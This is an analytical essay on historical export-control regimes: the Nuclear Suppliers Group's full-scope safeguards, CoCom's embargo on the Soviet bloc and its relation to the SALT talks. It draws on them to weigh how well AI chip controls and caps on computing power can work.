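In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993) describes how exporters had wanted assurances of peaceful use since the 1950s, but competed for sales and did not all ask for the same assurances. After the test, the United States brought the main suppliers together in London. The Soviet Union took part from the start because, like the United States, it did not want more countries to get the bomb.

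The suppliers, who became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published their first guidelines in 1978. A buyer had to accept safeguards on its nuclear imports, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but could still run other, uninspected plants. The US Congress went further that year with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required full-scope safeguards, covering all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. France and West Germany had resisted such a rule for the group because they wanted to sell reactors to countries that would refuse it.

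Buyers could easily avoid the American condition of full-scope safeguards while other suppliers did not require it. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station for thirty years, but India would not accept the safeguards. After a long dispute, the two governments arranged in 1982 for France, an American ally, to supply the fuel instead. India kept its reactors running without opening its uninspected plants to inspection.

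According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, the group did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991. Individual governments gradually changed their minds about the full-scope condition. West Germany adopted it in 1990, and France and Britain followed in 1991. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors discovered that Iraq had used imported equipment in a secret bomb programme, which embarrassed the companies and governments that had supplied the equipment. Few countries were ordering reactors by then, so suppliers also had less business to lose.

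At a meeting in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The IAEA's *Statement on full scope safeguards* (1992) contains the text, and the group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) describes the condition as a common policy for all significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons. The members also agreed to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* counts 67 categories of these goods. The group added the safeguards requirement to its guidelines in 1993.

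The American condition became a common one after fourteen years, once the main competitors had adopted it. The existing Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped. Its members without nuclear weapons already had to accept full-scope safeguards, so the old guidelines had given countries outside the treaty easier terms than those inside it, an advantage the 1992 rule removed. Proposals to make chip sales conditional on AI inspections have no such treaty to build on, and fourteen years would span many generations of chips.

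The rule outlasted American dominance of the nuclear market, but it did not stop every country that wanted nuclear weapons. India tested weapons again in 1998, and Pakistan, which had smuggled in much of its technology, tested its own weeks later. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted full-scope safeguards in the early 1990s, though changes of government and policy at home probably mattered more than pressure from suppliers. In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. Common rules are harder to drop than national ones, but a powerful member can still obtain an exception.

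### CoCom and the SALT talks

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950 the United States and its allies used it to keep weapons, nuclear equipment and strategic industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, had no treaty and acted by consensus. European governments thought the early lists of controlled goods were too broad because they wanted to trade with the East, and in 1954 the members cut the lists substantially.

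CoCom's export controls helped slow Soviet computing but did not stop it. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and their factories began producing the copies in the early 1970s. By then IBM was selling the next generation. Copying gave the Soviet Union usable machines but kept it years behind. CoCom was only partly responsible for this lag. Soviet factories also had little reason to innovate and few commercial customers to please.

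In the most famous breach of CoCom's rules, companies from two allied countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, sold a Soviet shipyard advanced milling machines and the computers to control them in the early 1980s. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. Some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived, so the size of the damage is disputed. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Nobody has estimated the cost to the Soviet Union as precisely.

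The CoCom embargo was in force throughout the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range missiles and bombers between 1969 and 1979. They signed the first agreements in May 1972. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS to protest the trials of dissidents, and the two governments still signed SALT II eleven months later. In response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter tightened the embargo and asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty.

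The Cold War record fits the evidence from 2024 to 2026 that export controls and security talks can proceed separately. But SALT limited missiles, which the Soviet Union built itself and never expected to buy from the West, so negotiators could agree on a number of launchers without discussing CoCom. In AI negotiations, a cap on computing power would bring the chip controls into the talks.

CoCom did not help verify SALT. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. Satellites could count missile silos. They can also find large data centres, but they cannot count the chips inside.

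CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. It had lasted 44 years without a treaty because its members, though they quarreled about trade, agreed on who the adversary was. US allies today agree less on whether China is an adversary.

### How chips differ from uranium

The table compares AI chips with the goods that governments controlled in the earlier cases.

| | Uranium in the 1940s | Nuclear dual-use goods | CoCom electronics | AI chips |
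|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One trust with 97 per cent of output | 6 to 59 makers of each item | Companies in many allied countries | One to three companies at many steps |
| Main customers | Governments | Industry | Industry | Technology companies |
| How quickly the goods become outdated | They do not | Slowly | Within years | Within years |
| What the target needs | Enough for a bomb | Enough for a bomb | Enough to keep up | Enough to keep up |

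The figures for nuclear goods and AI chips come from Belfield, who concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. That concentration makes chips easier to control than uranium enrichment equipment, at least while it lasts.

The last row of the table matters most for delay. A country that wants a bomb needs a certain amount of uranium, and the monopoly has failed once the country has it. If the world produces W tons a year, the controlling countries hold a share c, and the target can buy everything else, it will take

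T = M ÷ (W × (1 − c))

years to collect the M tons it needs. Suppose world output is 1,000 tons a year and the target needs 100. Control over 97 per cent of output then delays it by about 3.3 years, and control over 90 per cent by only one year. A near-total monopoly still buys only a few years, even before the target opens its own mines.

When chip controls are meant to preserve a lead, CoCom's effect on Soviet computers is a better guide than the uranium monopoly. A country limited to 3 per cent of the world's new chips does not catch up after 3.3 years, because its rivals keep adding to their own stock and the older chips lose value. Controls can therefore remain useful even after the country starts making its own chips, as long as its factories stay well behind.

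If the aim is instead to prevent one particular dangerous capability, chips resemble uranium and may be even harder to control. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends largely on physics, so inspectors can use much the same threshold for decades. A limit on computing power has to keep falling as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that experts revise the limit regularly, and notes that the European Commission can already update the threshold in EU law without full parliamentary approval. Two rival governments would find this harder because each revision would reopen negotiations between them.

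China is also a more capable target than the Soviet Union was, because its companies sell to the world and can fund research from those sales, while Soviet electronics factories served a closed economy. Western suppliers have more to lose as well, since the Soviet bloc bought little of the electronics made by CoCom's members, and ASML still has large sales in China. Lamberth and Scharre add that civilian engineers do most of the work on AI and that it has many civilian uses, so an embargo on chips affects hospitals and online shops as well as weapons laboratories.

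A government might also regard a cap on computing power as a much larger sacrifice than the 1972 SALT ceilings on missiles, unless it feared the AI systems themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and retaliate. By 1972 both superpowers could do that, so they could accept the ceilings without endangering their security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful.

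The timing of SALT is evidence against the view that a large lead produces an agreement. The Soviet Union would not accept limits in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, but it did in 1972, when it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Better spy satellites and two decades of nuclear crises had also made agreement easier, so parity may not have been the decisive change. But if China, like the Soviet Union, will accept limits only once it has nearly caught up, controls that keep it far behind will also delay the agreement they are supposed to complement.
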